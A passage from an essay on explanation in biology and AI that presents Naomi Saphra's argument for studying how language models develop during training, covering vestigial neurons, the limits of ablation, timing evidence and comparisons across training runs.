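Beak depth seems to matter much more in the second population, though every bird's bite works the same way. The percentages describe how beaks and muscles vary among these birds, so they do not measure how much of one bird's bite is due to its beak. The beak and the muscles are still distinct parts, and researchers can measure how the bite changes when either one does.

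### Explaining a language model by its history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, has brought the historical side of this debate into interpretability. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts Dobzhansky's remark about biology and evolution to say that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Most interpretability researchers examine finished models to find out how they work. Saphra wants to know why they work that way, which she thinks requires studying how their internal structures developed.

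Unlike natural selection, gradient descent changes the parameters of a single network, which matters for Sober's argument. It is more like teaching a child to read than testing which children can, so training history can explain why a particular network has its parameters. Guess and check is closer to the reading test, since it keeps or discards networks without changing them.

Neander's point about earlier steps affecting later ones does apply to training neural networks. As a student, Saphra tried to train networks on informal social media text. The natural approach was to start with more structured text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, but she found that starting with an easy task causes trouble at larger scales. Small events early in training can also push a model in a direction it can't recover from.

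Saphra warns that a conspicuous structure may be vestigial, having developed early in training and no longer mattering. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly only to one class, such as cats, and so look essential, but performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need selective neurons to classify images well, but weaker evidence about a finished network that already has them, because a network trained without them can develop a different solution. Ablating the neurons after training tests whether the finished network depends on them, while studying training can explain why they are there.

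She also thinks ablation has limits. If switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts of the model. Looking at when each part or ability develops during training can help distinguish the two. In one masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words, the grasp of some difficult grammar improved rapidly right after a certain internal structure appeared. The timing suggests a connection, but timing alone can't rule out that some other change in the network caused both.

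Comparing many training runs gives stronger evidence, because a connection that appears across many runs is less likely to be an accident of one network's history. Saphra and her colleagues varied only the random starting conditions and looked for internal structures that correlated with how the models generalised. This is difficult with the largest models, because companies rarely release the versions saved during training, and researchers even more rarely see more than one run.
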